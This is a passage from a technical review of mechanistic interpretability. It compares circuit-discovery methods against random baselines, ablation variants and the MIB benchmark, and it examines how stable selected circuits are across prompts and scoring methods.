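Random sets are unnecessary in a small enough model. Rai and Ganguly (2026), in *Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, studied a transformer with 16 heads that classifies jets, the sprays of particles produced in collisions, by whether they came from a top quark. They kept the six heads that mattered most when ablated one at a time and zeroed the other ten. The six heads reached an AUC of 0.953, compared with 0.979 for the full model. AUC is the probability that the model scores a random top-quark jet above a random jet of the other kind.

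They also tested 200 random six-head sets, of which eight did at least as well. That puts the selection at the 96th percentile, with p = 9/201 = 0.045. The random sets had a mean of 0.869 and a standard deviation of 0.125, so the selection was only 0.67 standard deviations above the mean, which would be about the 75th percentile in a normal distribution. The observed percentile is the better summary here because the scores are not normally distributed. Some sets lose most of the signal and score below 0.65, while many others do nearly as well as the full model.

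There are only 16!/(6! × 10!) = 8,008 six-head sets. Testing them all would give the exact probability that a random set scores at least 0.953. The estimate from the 200 draws is that about 320 sets do, but the true number could plausibly be anywhere from 160 to 620. Rai and Ganguly note that a full count would give an exact rank but take much more computing. However, they scored each random set on 50,000 jets, and scoring all 8,008 sets on 5,000 jets each would take only about four times as much computing as their 200 draws.

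So many sets do well partly because a single head, L0H1, reaches 88.6% of the full model's AUC by itself and belongs to 3,003 of the 8,008 sets. A stricter control would include L0H1 in every set and draw only the other five heads, which would test whether those five were well chosen. Rai and Ganguly also used the test data for their analyses by default, which may have given the selected set an advantage over the random ones, though probably a small one with so few heads and so many jets.

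### Published circuits against random subnetworks

*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2024) applied statistical tests to six published circuits. Two are from small transformers compiled from programs, so the correct circuit is known. The other four are for IOI and Greater-Than in GPT-2 small, Python documentation in a four-layer model, and induction in a two-layer model. Induction means continuing a sequence that appeared earlier, such as completing "Vernon Dursley and Petunia Durs" with "ley".

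One test compared published circuits with 100 random circuits at each size. Each random circuit started empty and gained random walks from input to output until it had enough edges. A published circuit passed if it was more faithful than at least 96 of the 100, the number needed to show with statistical significance that it beats over 90% of random circuits. The IOI and Greater-Than circuits passed even when the random circuits contained 90% of the model's edges, and the documentation and induction circuits passed when they contained 30%.

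Beating much larger random circuits is stronger evidence than beating random circuits of the same size. But even a very large random circuit is likely to lack an essential edge. If a random circuit included each edge independently with 90% probability, it would contain every edge of a given 40-edge circuit only about 1.5% of the time.

In the removal test, the result depended on whether the random circuits could include edges from the published circuit. When Shi and colleagues drew the random circuits only from the other edges, removing the published circuit did significantly more damage than removing a random one in all four cases, but the documentation circuit no longer passed the test when they drew from the whole model.

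For IOI and Greater-Than, ablating the entire model did less damage than ablating only the published circuit when the ablation was counterfactual, but not when it used zeros. Replacing every component's value with its value on the altered sentence is the same as running the model normally on that sentence, whereas replacing only some values produces a mixture that never occurs in a normal run. Shi and colleagues conclude that damage from removal isn't enough to judge a circuit.

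### Induction heads and layer-matched controls

Xu (2026), in *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, looked for induction heads in three models with about 1 billion active parameters. Pythia-1B and OLMo-1B are dense, meaning every token uses the whole network. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model, in which each token passes through only a few of many alternative MLP blocks. Xu selected heads that, on a repeated token, attended to the position after the token's earlier occurrence at least 50 times as much as they would if their attention were spread uniformly. Xu then zeroed these heads and tested the models on 2,000 sequences of random tokens. As a control, Xu zeroed the same number of other heads in each affected layer.

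| Model | Heads selected | Accuracy, intact model | Accuracy, selected heads removed | Accuracy, random heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | 3 | 4.05% | 0.25% | 4.40% |
| OLMo-1B | 3 | 1.00% | 0.05% | 2.20% |
| OLMoE | 4 | 4.80% | 0.00% | 1.30% |

Removing the selected heads eliminated 94%, 95% and 100% of the models' accuracy. These losses are less impressive than they sound because the models were rarely right to begin with; OLMo-1B, for example, went from 20 correct answers to one. In OLMoE, removing the random heads also eliminated 73% of the accuracy, which Xu attributes to the many related heads in those layers.

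Each control in the table is a single random draw, which can be unreliable. In Xu's own check on a larger set of heads in Pythia-1B, the original draw raised accuracy from 4.05% to 36.05%, but eight more draws averaged 8.02% and ranged from 0.65% to 28.30%. He considers one draw adequate when its effect is small, but other draws could still have large effects. At least one set of controls is also probably wrong, because the same three control figures appear beside his results for previous-token heads, even though those sets contain eight or nine heads, mostly in other layers.

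The evidence is clearer in a model with 51 million parameters, which Xu trained to recall a code word from earlier in the text. Removing four selected heads from the first layer lowered accuracy from 84.3% to 15.1%, while removing each of two control sets from the same layer left accuracy at 84.7% and 83.1%. Removing all 16 heads in the layer lowered accuracy to 12.9%, so the four selected heads accounted for nearly everything the layer contributed to this task.

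### Groups of heads that are active together

Xu (2026), in *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads*, tested the same three models but selected heads by co-activation. He recorded how strongly each head focused on any one position in each text, then grouped heads that tended to be unusually focused on the same texts. He chose which group to test partly by function, using labels for known types of head. In his closure test, he zeroed the group and compared the damage with that from zeroing five random sets of the same size. The table shows changes in loss, a measure of prediction error, so positive numbers mean damage.

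| Model and text | Heads in group | Change in loss, group removed | Change in loss, random sets removed (mean ± standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B, synthetic | 5 | +1.85 | +0.60 ± 0.69 |
| Pythia-1B, synthetic | 25 | +2.69 | +1.47 ± 0.60 |
| OLMo-1B, natural | 10 | +1.44 | −0.12 ± 0.04 |
| Pythia-1B, natural | 9 | +0.05 | −0.24 ± 0.15 |
| OLMoE, natural, texts used to find the group | 22 | −0.65 | −0.08 ± 0.11 |
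| OLMoE, natural, other texts | 22 | −1.25 | −0.20 ± 0.07 |

Xu counts all four tests on dense models as passes, though he calls the 25-head group in Pythia-1B a weak pass. The OLMoE group failed because removing it improved the model's predictions, and by much more than removing random heads did. It had seemed promising because the grouping it came from matched the known types of head better than any of ten groupings made from randomly divided texts. The group would have passed a test of only whether the effect was unusual, so the test must also specify the expected direction.

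The passes are weaker evidence than they appear. With five draws, p can't fall below 0.17 unless we assume a distribution. Xu instead reports how many standard deviations separate each group from its controls, which is 1.83 for OLMo-1B on synthetic text. Even assuming a normal distribution, this corresponds to a p-value of about 0.09, because five draws give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation. All five selected heads were in the first layer, which has 11 others, so Xu could have tested all 462 possible control sets.

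For OLMo-1B on natural text, the gap between the selected heads and the random controls was 36 standard deviations. Xu notes that this is partly because the controls varied so little, and that the damage was smaller than on synthetic text. The choice of controls may also have widened the gap, because they apparently came from the whole model, while all ten selected heads were in the first two layers. A uniform draw would include only 0.9 heads from those layers on average. On synthetic text, even random heads from the first layer raised the loss by 0.60, so much of the result may be due to which layers the selected heads were in.

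For Pythia-1B on natural text, the loss rose by only 0.05, but the logit of the correct token fell by 3.00, or 52.5 standard deviations relative to the controls. Xu takes this to mean that later layers make up for much of the group's contribution. However, lowering every logit by the same amount leaves the probabilities unchanged. Since the loss barely changed, the other logits must have fallen by nearly as much overall. The fall in accuracy from 27.9% to 21.1% is better evidence that the group mattered.

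### Why beating chance is not enough

Beating a suitable random control shows that a selection is relevant to the task, but not that it is unique. In the jet tagger, roughly 300 other sets probably do as well as the chosen six heads. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) compares each of 75 circuits with 100 random edge sets of the same size, and every circuit ranks at the 100th percentile, so the comparison gives no basis for choosing between them. The choice may even depend on an arbitrary setting, since *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) reports that ACDC finds substantially different circuits when only the order of heads within each layer changes.

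Beating a random baseline also does not show that the selection is complete. In Pythia-1B, removing the three induction heads lowered accuracy on the induction task to 0.25%, and removing eight previous-token heads lowered it to zero. Xu notes that these two sets have no heads in common. Each set clearly beats its reported control, but neither is the whole circuit, because induction heads rely on information from previous-token heads.

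A selection can also beat chance while containing heads or edges that do nothing. If few other heads matter, a set of ten heads in which only five matter will still outperform most random sets of ten. Shi and colleagues found that they could remove about half of the edges in the Greater-Than circuit, and about a fifth of those in the IOI circuit, without making either circuit less faithful.

They also used three stricter tests, which compare a circuit with an ideal one. Equivalence requires the circuit and the full model to outperform each other about equally often. Independence requires the scores of the model without the circuit to be unrelated to the full model's scores. Minimality requires each edge to matter more than most edges on randomly added paths.

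| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both compiled circuits | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| IOI | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-Than | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Python documentation | Fail | Fail | Unclear |

It is unclear whether the documentation circuit is minimal, because the paper's main results list it as minimal but, according to its appendix, fewer than half of its edges were significant. All four circuits from trained models were more faithful than random circuits, but none came close to equivalence with the full model, which they outperformed on only 3–24% of inputs.

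## Comparing the methods at equal budgets

Several kinds of selection beat random sets of the same size. The main evidence on how they compare with each other comes from MIB, the 2025 benchmark that introduced CPR and CMD. Methods that score edges do much better on it than methods that score nodes, but part of that advantage comes from how the benchmark measures size.

### How MIB compares methods

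Mueller and colleagues used four models: GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 (0.5 billion parameters), Gemma-2 (2 billion) and Llama-3.1 (8 billion). The tasks were IOI, two-digit addition and subtraction, multiple-choice questions about the colour of an object named in the prompt, and school science questions from the easy and challenge sets of the AI2 Reasoning Challenge (ARC). The smaller models can't do all of these, so the results cover eleven combinations of model and task, counting addition and subtraction as one task.

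Each method scores every edge or every node, and the highest-scoring ones go into the circuit until it reaches the budget, which is 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 50% or 100% of the model's edges. Everything outside the circuit takes the value it has on an altered input. Mueller and colleagues rank by signed score for CPR and by absolute score for CMD. For the random baseline, they give every edge a random score between −1 and 1 and average the results over three seeds.

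CMD, the area between the faithfulness curve and 1, is easier to read with a few reference values. Suppose a method's circuits recover nothing up to one budget and everything from the next budget onwards:

| Recovers nothing up to | Recovers everything from | CMD |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 5% | 0.035 |
| 5% | 10% | 0.075 |
| 10% | 20% | 0.15 |
| 20% | 50% | 0.35 |
| 50% | 100% | 0.75 |

The random baseline scores between 0.68 and 0.75, so random circuits recover little or nothing even with half of the model's edges. This baseline is therefore easy to beat, and a method that scores close to it also recovers almost nothing.

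### Results on IOI

These are the CMD scores on IOI, where lower is better:

| Method | GPT-2 | Qwen-2.5 | Gemma-2 | Llama-3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random edge scores | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.74 |
| Node attribution | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.37 | 0.29 |
| Node attribution, integrated gradients | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.19 |
| Edge attribution | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| Edge attribution, integrated gradients (inputs) | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
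| Information flow routes | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.83 |

Edge attribution with integrated gradients appears to need only a few percent of the edges, while node attribution appears to need between 20% and 50%. On Llama's two ARC sets, where lower scores are better, node attribution barely beats random selection. It scores 0.69 on both sets, or 0.67 with integrated gradients, compared with 0.74 for random edges. Plain edge attribution scores 0.11 on the easy set and 0.18 on the challenge set.

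Information flow routes do worse than random edges on Gemma-2 and Llama-3.1. A CMD above 0.75 means that some of the circuits are worse than empty ones. For example, if the routes recover nothing in Llama at budgets up to 20%, a CMD of 0.83 implies a faithfulness of about −0.2 at 50%. The circuit at that budget would favour the altered input's answer more strongly than the fully ablated model does.

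Patching each edge exactly scored 0.02 on GPT-2 and 0.49 on Qwen-2.5, although it ought to do better than approximating the result. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they may have used too few examples because the method is slow. They also point out that exact patching measures the effect of ablating one edge alone, whereas testing a circuit involves ablating thousands together. A learned mask, which accounts for joint effects, scored 0.03 on both models but was no better than edge attribution overall.

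### How many edges a head counts for

Mueller and colleagues say node circuits probably do poorly because they treat including a node as equivalent to including all of its outgoing edges. The poor results of node circuits therefore don't establish that following connections works better than ranking components by importance.

GPT-2 small is an example of how much the rule matters. Each layer has 37 inputs that can receive an earlier head's output: the query, key and value inputs of its 12 heads, and the input of its MLP block. A head can also send its output to the MLP block in its own layer and to the final output. With layers numbered from 0 to 11, a head in layer L therefore has 37 × (11 − L) + 2 outgoing edges, out of the model's 32,491. This gives 409 outgoing edges for a head in layer 0 and 2 for a head in layer 11.

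| Layer of the head | Outgoing edges | Share of all edges |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 409 | 1.26% |
| 5 | 224 | 0.69% |
| 9 | 76 | 0.23% |
| 11 | 2 | 0.006% |

A budget of 1% is 324 edges, which is enough for four whole heads from layer 9 but not for one from layer 0, where two of the three duplicate-token heads in the IOI circuit are. An edge selection can include a duplicate-token head with four edges, one to each S-inhibition head that uses its signal.

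The same arithmetic applies to the whole IOI circuit that Wang and colleagues found by hand. Its 26 heads have 3,641 outgoing edges. Wang and colleagues also kept the twelve MLP blocks and the input, which brings the total to 6,540, or 20.1% of all edges in the model, just over the 20% budget. Only 1,770 of these edges (5.4% of the model's total) connect two parts of the circuit. The other 4,770 lead into heads outside it and have no effect on the answer, because those heads' outputs are ablated.

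Suppose this circuit recovered everything and no smaller one recovered anything. A node ranking that found exactly the right nodes would first succeed at the 50% budget and get a CMD of 0.35. An edge selection with the same nodes and every connection between them would fit within the 10% budget and get 0.075. The actual scores on GPT-2 are 0.38 for node attribution and 0.03 for edge attribution, so the size rule alone could produce much of the difference.

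For the benchmark's node scores, Mueller and colleagues rank single entries of each component's output vector instead of whole heads. One head can exceed the smallest budgets, so ranking whole heads would leave several circuits empty. Each entry counts as an equal fraction of the component's outgoing edges. GPT-2 small's vectors have 768 entries, so one entry from a layer 0 head counts as about half an edge. A small node circuit can therefore contain parts of many heads, and its score is weak evidence of how well a ranking of complete heads would do.

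The size rule matters less for CPR, because half of the area under the curve lies between the 50% and 100% budgets. Node attribution with integrated gradients had the highest CPR on multiple-choice questions in Gemma-2 (1.71, against 1.64 for the best edge method) and Llama-3.1 (1.87 against 1.05). These two results come from only 50 test questions, and an edge method led in the other nine combinations of model and task. Still, the two results show that edge selection isn't always better, especially when the goal is to find components that promote the right answer and the circuit doesn't need to be small.

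Counting heads instead of edges has the opposite bias, because a circuit with few edges can still involve most of the model's heads. Haider and colleagues' comparison of Edge Pruning with node pruning has this bias.

### Edges, causal scores and connectivity

At least three things could explain why the best edge methods do so well. Edges may be a finer unit of selection than nodes, scores that estimate the effect of an intervention may be better than scores that don't, or the way components are connected may carry useful information. MIB provides more evidence for some of these explanations than for others.

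There is strong evidence that selecting edges allows smaller circuits, because a method can then keep a head's useful connections and leave out the others. Node and edge attribution use the same linear approximation and need about the same amount of computing, so comparing them mostly isolates the effect of selecting edges instead of nodes. Edge attribution had the lower CMD in all eleven combinations. But the comparison doesn't show that edge scores identify better heads, because the benchmark never compares selections with equal numbers of heads.

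The best comparison for causal scores is between edge attribution and information flow routes, because both select edges and the size rule treats them alike. Edge attribution again had the lower CMD in all eleven combinations, although the routes did well on arithmetic in Llama (0.22, against 0.75 for random edges). However, the routes are only one non-causal method, and Mueller and colleagues had to adapt them to their version of the computational graph.

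Methods that use the altered inputs also have an advantage in this test. Edge attribution uses the same kind of replacement values during selection as during testing, while information flow routes use only the original sentences. When Mueller and colleagues selected edges by estimating the effect of mean ablation instead, edge attribution's CMD on IOI in GPT-2 rose from 0.03 to 0.29. A similar mismatch between selection and testing may explain some of the poor performance of information flow routes.

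MIB offers little evidence that connectivity adds information. Edge attribution ranks edges by importance, scoring each one separately and taking the highest-scoring ones whether or not they connect. Its scores reflect the network's structure because the gradient passes through everything after the edge, but the same is true of node attribution. Mueller and colleagues found that only information flow routes needed a search that builds a connected circuit. That method's scores for the edges into each node add up to one, so they can't be compared between nodes. The Technion group's linear programming, which also guarantees a connected circuit, brought only small and inconsistent gains.

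### Checking the methods against known circuits

Faithfulness measures whether a circuit reproduces the model's behaviour, but a circuit can do that without containing the connections the model uses. To check for this, Mueller and colleagues trained a small transformer, with six layers of four heads, to solve IOI using a circuit they specified in advance, following an earlier benchmark called InterpBench. They scored each method by its AUROC, which here is the probability that a random edge from the true circuit ranks above a random edge outside it. Guessing should give 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

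| Method | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Random edge scores | 0.44 |
| Exact edge patching | 0.28 |
| Node attribution | 0.30 |
| Node attribution, integrated gradients | 0.62 |
| Information flow routes | 0.71 |
| Edge attribution, integrated gradients (inputs) | 0.71 |
| Edge attribution | 0.73 |
| Learned edge mask | 0.74 |
| Edge attribution, integrated gradients (activations) | 0.81 |

Edge methods mostly rank highest here too, but their order differs from the CMD results. Information flow routes did as well as the method with the best average CMD and CPR, so their poor faithfulness scores don't mean they can't find a circuit. Edge attribution based on mean ablation scored 0.78, slightly better than the usual version's 0.73, although its CMD on IOI was worse in all four models. Both results fit the suspicion that CMD partly favours methods that select edges under the same ablation as the test.

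Exact edge patching and node attribution did worse than chance. Reversing their edge rankings would give AUROCs of about 0.7, so the scores contain information about the circuit, but they tend to rank the circuit's edges below the others. Results from one small model aren't enough to explain why. The random baseline was 0.06 away from its expected value even when averaged over three seeds, so small differences between methods are weak evidence that one is better than another.

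*Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (Tan, Maynard and colleagues, 2026) compared methods on 16 small transformers with known circuits. The transformers have 110 to 1,520 edges each and were trained to carry out short programs in a specified way. The paper also tested more directly than MIB whether connections add information.

Their argument for why connections should matter concerns two edges into the same component. Let u be the component's input, d₁ and d₂ the changes that patching each edge makes to it, and m(u) the resulting measure of performance. The interaction between the edges is the effect of patching both minus the sum of their separate effects:

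I = m(u + d₁ + d₂) − m(u + d₁) − m(u + d₂) + m(u) ≈ d₁ᵀ Q d₂

Q holds the second derivatives of m, which describe how its slope changes with u. The approximation is good when the changes are small. For example, suppose m(u) = u², u is 3, and patching each edge lowers u by 1. Patching one edge lowers m from 9 to 4, a change of −5, while patching both lowers it to 1, a change of −8. The separate effects add up to −10, so the interaction is 2. The formula also gives 2, since Q is 2 and d₁ and d₂ are both −1. Plain edge attribution misses this interaction because a linear approximation has no term for it.

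Tan and colleagues trained a graph neural network on 25 other models to predict which edges belong to a circuit. The network receives gradients and the activations on the original and altered prompts, and passes information between neighbouring parts of the graph. The version they selected by cross-validation had a median AUROC of 0.946 on the 16 test models. The median fell to 0.926 when they removed all the connections, which left the network with the same data about each edge but unable to combine it with data about neighbouring edges. Each median varied by about 0.014 between training runs, so the difference is small but probably real.

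This doesn't show that the real connections matter, since any exchange of information might help. So Tan and colleagues also tried connecting every component to every other one. The table gives the median AUROCs for five types of network that work directly on the computational graph.

| Type of network | Real connections | No connections | All possible connections |
|---|---|---|---|
| DirGraphConv | 0.944 | 0.905 | 0.940 |
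| DirGCN | 0.962 | 0.936 | 0.937 |
| DirSAGE | 0.942 | 0.925 | 0.937 |
| DirGAT | 0.953 | 0.947 | 0.955 |
| DAGformer | 0.862 | 0.889 | 0.935 |

The first four types average 0.950 with the real connections, 0.928 with none and 0.942 with all possible connections. Using all possible connections, which carries no information about the model, therefore keeps nearly two-thirds of the gain. In this table, the networks learned from one label for each connection into a head. When they learned from separate labels for its query, key and value inputs, the averages were about 0.940, 0.915 and 0.919, so most of the gain depended on the real connections. The DAGformer did better without connections than with the real ones under both kinds of labels. Overall, the real connections seem to add a little information, which only some networks can use.

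The effect is larger among the highest-ranked edges, which matter most for a small circuit. Tan and colleagues also limited each selected circuit to the size of the true one. Precision is the share of selected edges that belong to the true circuit, and recall is the share of the true circuit's edges that the method selected.

| Method | Median precision | Median recall |
|---|---|---|
| Graph network, real connections | 0.534 | 0.462 |
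| Graph network, no connections | 0.381 | 0.300 |
| ACDC | 0.708 | 0.562 |
| Edge attribution | 0.600 | 0.586 |
| Edge attribution, integrated gradients | 0.583 | 0.583 |
| Learned edge mask | 0.500 | 0.473 |
| Learned node mask | 0.500 | 0.362 |

The graph network had a median AUROC of 0.946, but nearly half of the edges it selected were wrong. The true circuits contain a median of only 5.7% of the edges, so a method can rank most of the other edges correctly and still make many mistakes near the top. ACDC and edge attribution did better at this size without learning from known circuits, but every method in the table missed about two-fifths or more of the true circuit.

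The two learned masks also help separate the effect of selecting edges rather than nodes from the effect of MIB's size rule, which counts a node as all of its outgoing edges. The masks use the same training procedure and differ mainly in whether the gates are on edges or nodes. The edge mask had an average CMD of 0.047, and the node mask 0.138. The node mask's budget is a share of the node gates, so the size rule doesn't apply to it. The masks aren't compared at equal numbers of edges, but the result suggests that edges keep some of their advantage without the rule.

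Which method scores best also depends on how one computes the AUROC. Tan and colleagues' main results use MIB's ten budgets, and edge attribution with integrated gradients has the highest median. When they used every possible score threshold instead, ACDC came first with 0.979. Removing the graph network's connections also lowered its median from 0.945 to 0.858, a much larger drop than with the ten budgets. These are all small models built for the purpose, so the order of the methods and the size of the gaps may differ in ordinary language models.

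### The 2025 shared task

The competition that Arad and colleagues describe used the same tasks, models and budgets as MIB. Three teams entered eight methods for finding circuits. The table shows the IOI scores of several of these methods, with edge attribution for comparison. All scores are from the private test set, which contains names that don't appear in the training data.

| Method | CMD, GPT-2 | CMD, Qwen-2.5 | CPR, GPT-2 | CPR, Qwen-2.5 |
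|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edge attribution, integrated gradients (inputs) | 0.03 | 0.02 | 1.89 | 1.73 |
| Average of three edge attribution methods | 0.02 | 0.02 | 2.11 | 1.88 |
| The same average with a learned mask added | 0.03 | 0.02 | 2.43 | 1.88 |
| Technion entry | 0.02 | 0.01 | 1.89 | 1.71 |
| Whole-path scores | 0.02 | 0.57 | 2.24 | 0.35 |

Averaging the scores of several methods gave the most consistent improvement. The version that includes a learned mask trains it starting from edge attribution scores, then averages the result with the scores of the three attribution methods. This raised CPR by 29% on GPT-2 and 9% on Qwen-2.5. CMD hardly changed, but it had little room to improve on this task. Averaging uses no extra information about how edges connect, so it may help because the methods make different errors.

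Scoring whole paths is the most direct attempt to use connectivity. The method removes or replaces the contribution of one complete path from input to output, whereas ablating an edge changes every path that runs through it. It did well on GPT-2, but on Qwen-2.5 its CMD was 0.57, closer to the random baseline's 0.72 than to edge attribution's 0.02. Scoring complete paths therefore does not reliably improve on scoring edges.

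The Technion entry, which selects connected circuits, matched edge attribution's CPR on GPT-2 and was slightly behind on Qwen-2.5. The entry looks better on both models in Arad and colleagues' table, because the edge attribution scores there (1.85 and 1.63) match those on MIB's public test set. On multiple-choice questions in Llama-3.1, the entry's CMD was 0.45, about three times that of edge attribution with integrated gradients.

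### Ranking single neurons

Using finer units can also help, even without selecting edges. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) separately scored each unit inside Llama-3.1's MLP blocks on subject-verb agreement, such as choosing "are" after "The parents". They kept the highest-scoring units and replaced the others with their average values.

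An MLP block computes one activation per neuron, then mixes these activations into the vector it adds to the residual stream. Ranking the neurons gave circuits about 100 times smaller than ranking the entries of this output vector. Arora and colleagues suggest this is because the block applies its nonlinear function to each neuron separately, which gives individual neurons a significance that the output entries lack. MIB's node methods rank output entries, which may be another reason for their poor results, though the task and ablation were different.

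Arora and colleagues selected neurons with RelP, a scoring method that treats the attention weights and other nonlinear steps as constants and then takes a single gradient. About 200 MLP neurons were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness. Ablating everything else in the MLP blocks removed little of the behaviour, and ablating only those neurons removed nearly all of it. RelP did better than integrated gradients, which used ten backward passes.

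This is a strong result for ranking units one at a time, but it concerns MLP neurons on a simple grammatical task, and the attention heads stayed active throughout. Most connections between neurons were also dispensable. Arora and colleagues ranked the edges between the top 1,000 neurons and passed 80% faithfulness with about 100,000 of them. They report this as 10% of the candidates, but it is still far more than a person could follow.

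RelP made less difference on MIB, where the units are whole heads and MLP blocks. RelP and plain edge attribution both had an average CMD of 0.08 across Llama's five tasks, although Arora and colleagues describe RelP as the best method on the benchmark. Node attribution averaged 0.45.

### Orderings compared at equal numbers of heads

Counting heads instead of edges avoids MIB's size rule. *How Much Does Attention Actually Attend?* (Hassid, Peng and colleagues, 2022) includes an early comparison of this kind. It tested how much language models depend on attention weights that change with the input by replacing a head's weights with their average over many texts. The head still moved information between positions, but always in the same proportions.

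To decide which heads to replace first, Hassid and colleagues gave each head a number λ between 0 and 1 and set its attention weights to

B = λA + (1 − λ)C

where A holds the normal weights and C the averages. They learned all the λs together while training a classifier on the model's internal representations, with the model itself fixed. A low λ suggests that the head can do without its normal attention weights, so those heads went first. They then trained and tested the classifier again without the λs, at several fractions of replaced heads.

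They compared this learned order for replacing heads with four others on RoBERTa-base, which has 144 heads, using a task where the model judges whether one sentence follows from another. The other four orders were layer by layer from first to last, layer by layer from last to first, random, and the reverse of the learned order. The learned order gave the best accuracy at every fraction of heads replaced, and the reversed order was the worst of the five.

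The two layer orders can represent the simplest orderings by connectivity, since counting edges in an unweighted graph only sorts heads by layer. Neither did as well as an order learned from the task, but the learned order had the advantage of using task data. An ordering based on weighted connections could use the same data, so this result doesn't show that it would also do worse than the learned order.

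The differences between orders were also limited, because every order starts and ends at the same two accuracies, 78% with normal attention weights in every head and 69% with averaged weights in every head. Averaging the weights also differs from ablating whole heads, because a head whose attention pattern hardly varies can still carry information that the model needs.

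## Testing whether a selected circuit is stable and unique

A circuit can recover most of a model's behaviour and outperform every random set of heads of the same size, yet still contain heads that a slightly different test or set of prompts would have left out. Researchers can check for this by changing the ablation, the prompts, or the search itself, one at a time.

### Changing the ablation

The 87% figure for the IOI circuit comes from one version of the keep-only test, which uses mean ablation of whole heads at specific token positions. In 2024, Miller and colleagues kept the circuit fixed and varied the test.

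| Change to the test | Effect on the circuit's score |
|---|---|
| Ablate edges instead of whole heads | Much higher |
| Use values from other sentences instead of averages | Lower |
| Ignore the circuit's token positions | Lower |
| Compute the averages from more sentences | Higher |
| Use only sentences that begin with the repeated name | Higher |
| Compute a percentage for each prompt, then average | Much higher |

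The same circuit could score above 100% or below 0%. Wang and colleagues described their circuit by its edges and token positions, so the edge-level test at those positions matches their claim most closely. The circuit's median score on that test was well over 100%.

The order of averaging matters because a ratio of averages differs from an average of ratios. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 3 and 1. Dividing the circuit's average of 2 by the full model's average of 2.25 gives a score of 89%. The separate percentages for the two prompts are 75% and 200%, which average 138%.

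Scores on single prompts vary even more. Miller and colleagues found some in the tens of thousands of percent, and scores for the middle half of the prompts spanned up to 50 percentage points. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) argues that such variation is largely harmless, because extremely poor scores often come from how the measure is defined rather than from a defect in the circuit. A small denominator can produce such scores. If the full model's logit difference is 0.01 and the circuit's is 1, the score is 10,000%. But small denominators explain the outliers better than the wide range in the middle half.

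The right ablation depends on what the circuit is supposed to explain. Miller and colleagues describe a tiny compiled transformer that computes, at each position, the share of characters so far that are "x". One of its edges carries only information about position. Zero ablation destroys that information, so the edge has to be in the circuit. If the edge's value is instead replaced with its value from an altered input, the information is preserved, because positions are the same in both inputs, and the edge can be left out. ACDC did poorly on compiled models with altered inputs because Conmy and colleagues graded its results against a circuit that assumed zero ablation. When Miller and colleagues used the same ablation to find the circuits and to define the correct ones, ACDC and two other methods recovered them perfectly.

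Testing a circuit's components instead of its edges can also greatly raise the score. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* found that one set of edges in Pythia-1.4B had an accuracy of about 12% alone, but 97% when the test kept every outgoing edge of their source components.

### Measuring overlap

To check whether two selections agree, researchers usually compute the Jaccard index, the number of items in both sets divided by the number in at least one:

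J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

The index, J, is 0 if the sets have nothing in common and 1 if they are identical. For sets of equal size that partly overlap, J is lower than the share of items in common. Two lists of ten heads that share eight contain 12 different heads, so J is 8/12, or 0.67, although 80% of each list is shared. Unequal sizes also limit J. If a circuit of 20 edges contains all 5 edges of a smaller circuit, J is only 0.25.

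The Jaccard index of two circuits is hard to interpret without the value expected by chance, because random circuits also overlap, and larger ones overlap more. Two random circuits that each contain 3% of a model's edges have an index of about 0.015, compared with about 0.33 for two that each contain half of the edges.

### Repeating the selection on other prompts

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, treat a circuit as an estimate that is based on a sample of prompts and has a margin of error. They first measured how much each edge's effect varies between prompts on IOI in GPT-2 small. The standard deviation was often about half the mean with exact patching, and often exceeded the mean with edge attribution.

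Averaging over prompts reduces this noise. If the standard deviation equals the mean, an average over 100 prompts has a standard error of 10% of the mean. The strongest edges would then nearly always be selected, but edges close to the cutoff could easily move in or out of the selection.

They then repeated the whole selection on different data, using edge attribution with integrated gradients. They drew 100 bootstrap resamples of the original prompts, generated new datasets and reworded the prompts. The table gives the average Jaccard index between the resulting circuits.

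| Model and task | Bootstrap | New datasets | Reworded prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, IOI | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, IOI | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, Greater-Than | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, subject-verb agreement | 0.66 | 0.80 | not tested |
| Average of all models and tasks | 0.56 | 0.79 | 0.80 |

Two circuits of equal size share 80% of their edges when the index is 0.67, and 56% when it is 0.39. The averages include subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small, a trivial case where the index was 1.00, apparently because the circuit was a single edge. Without that case, the bootstrap average is 0.50.

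The bootstrap gave less stable circuits than new datasets did, which is surprising because new prompts from the same source should add about as much sampling noise. The bootstrap circuits were also much worse. For Llama-3.2-1B on IOI, they disagreed with the full model on 66% of prompts, compared with 15% for the circuits from new datasets. The low overlap may therefore come more from poor circuits than from resampling. GPT-2's bootstrap circuits for IOI disagreed with the model on only 11% of prompts, so their index of 0.67 is more informative.

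Changing the scoring method can alter the selected circuit more than changing the prompts does. On IOI in GPT-2 small, Méloux and colleagues got a 20-edge circuit when they integrated gradients over the inputs and a 5-edge circuit when they integrated over the activations. The two circuits share only one edge, but they disagreed with the full model about equally often (11% and 10%).

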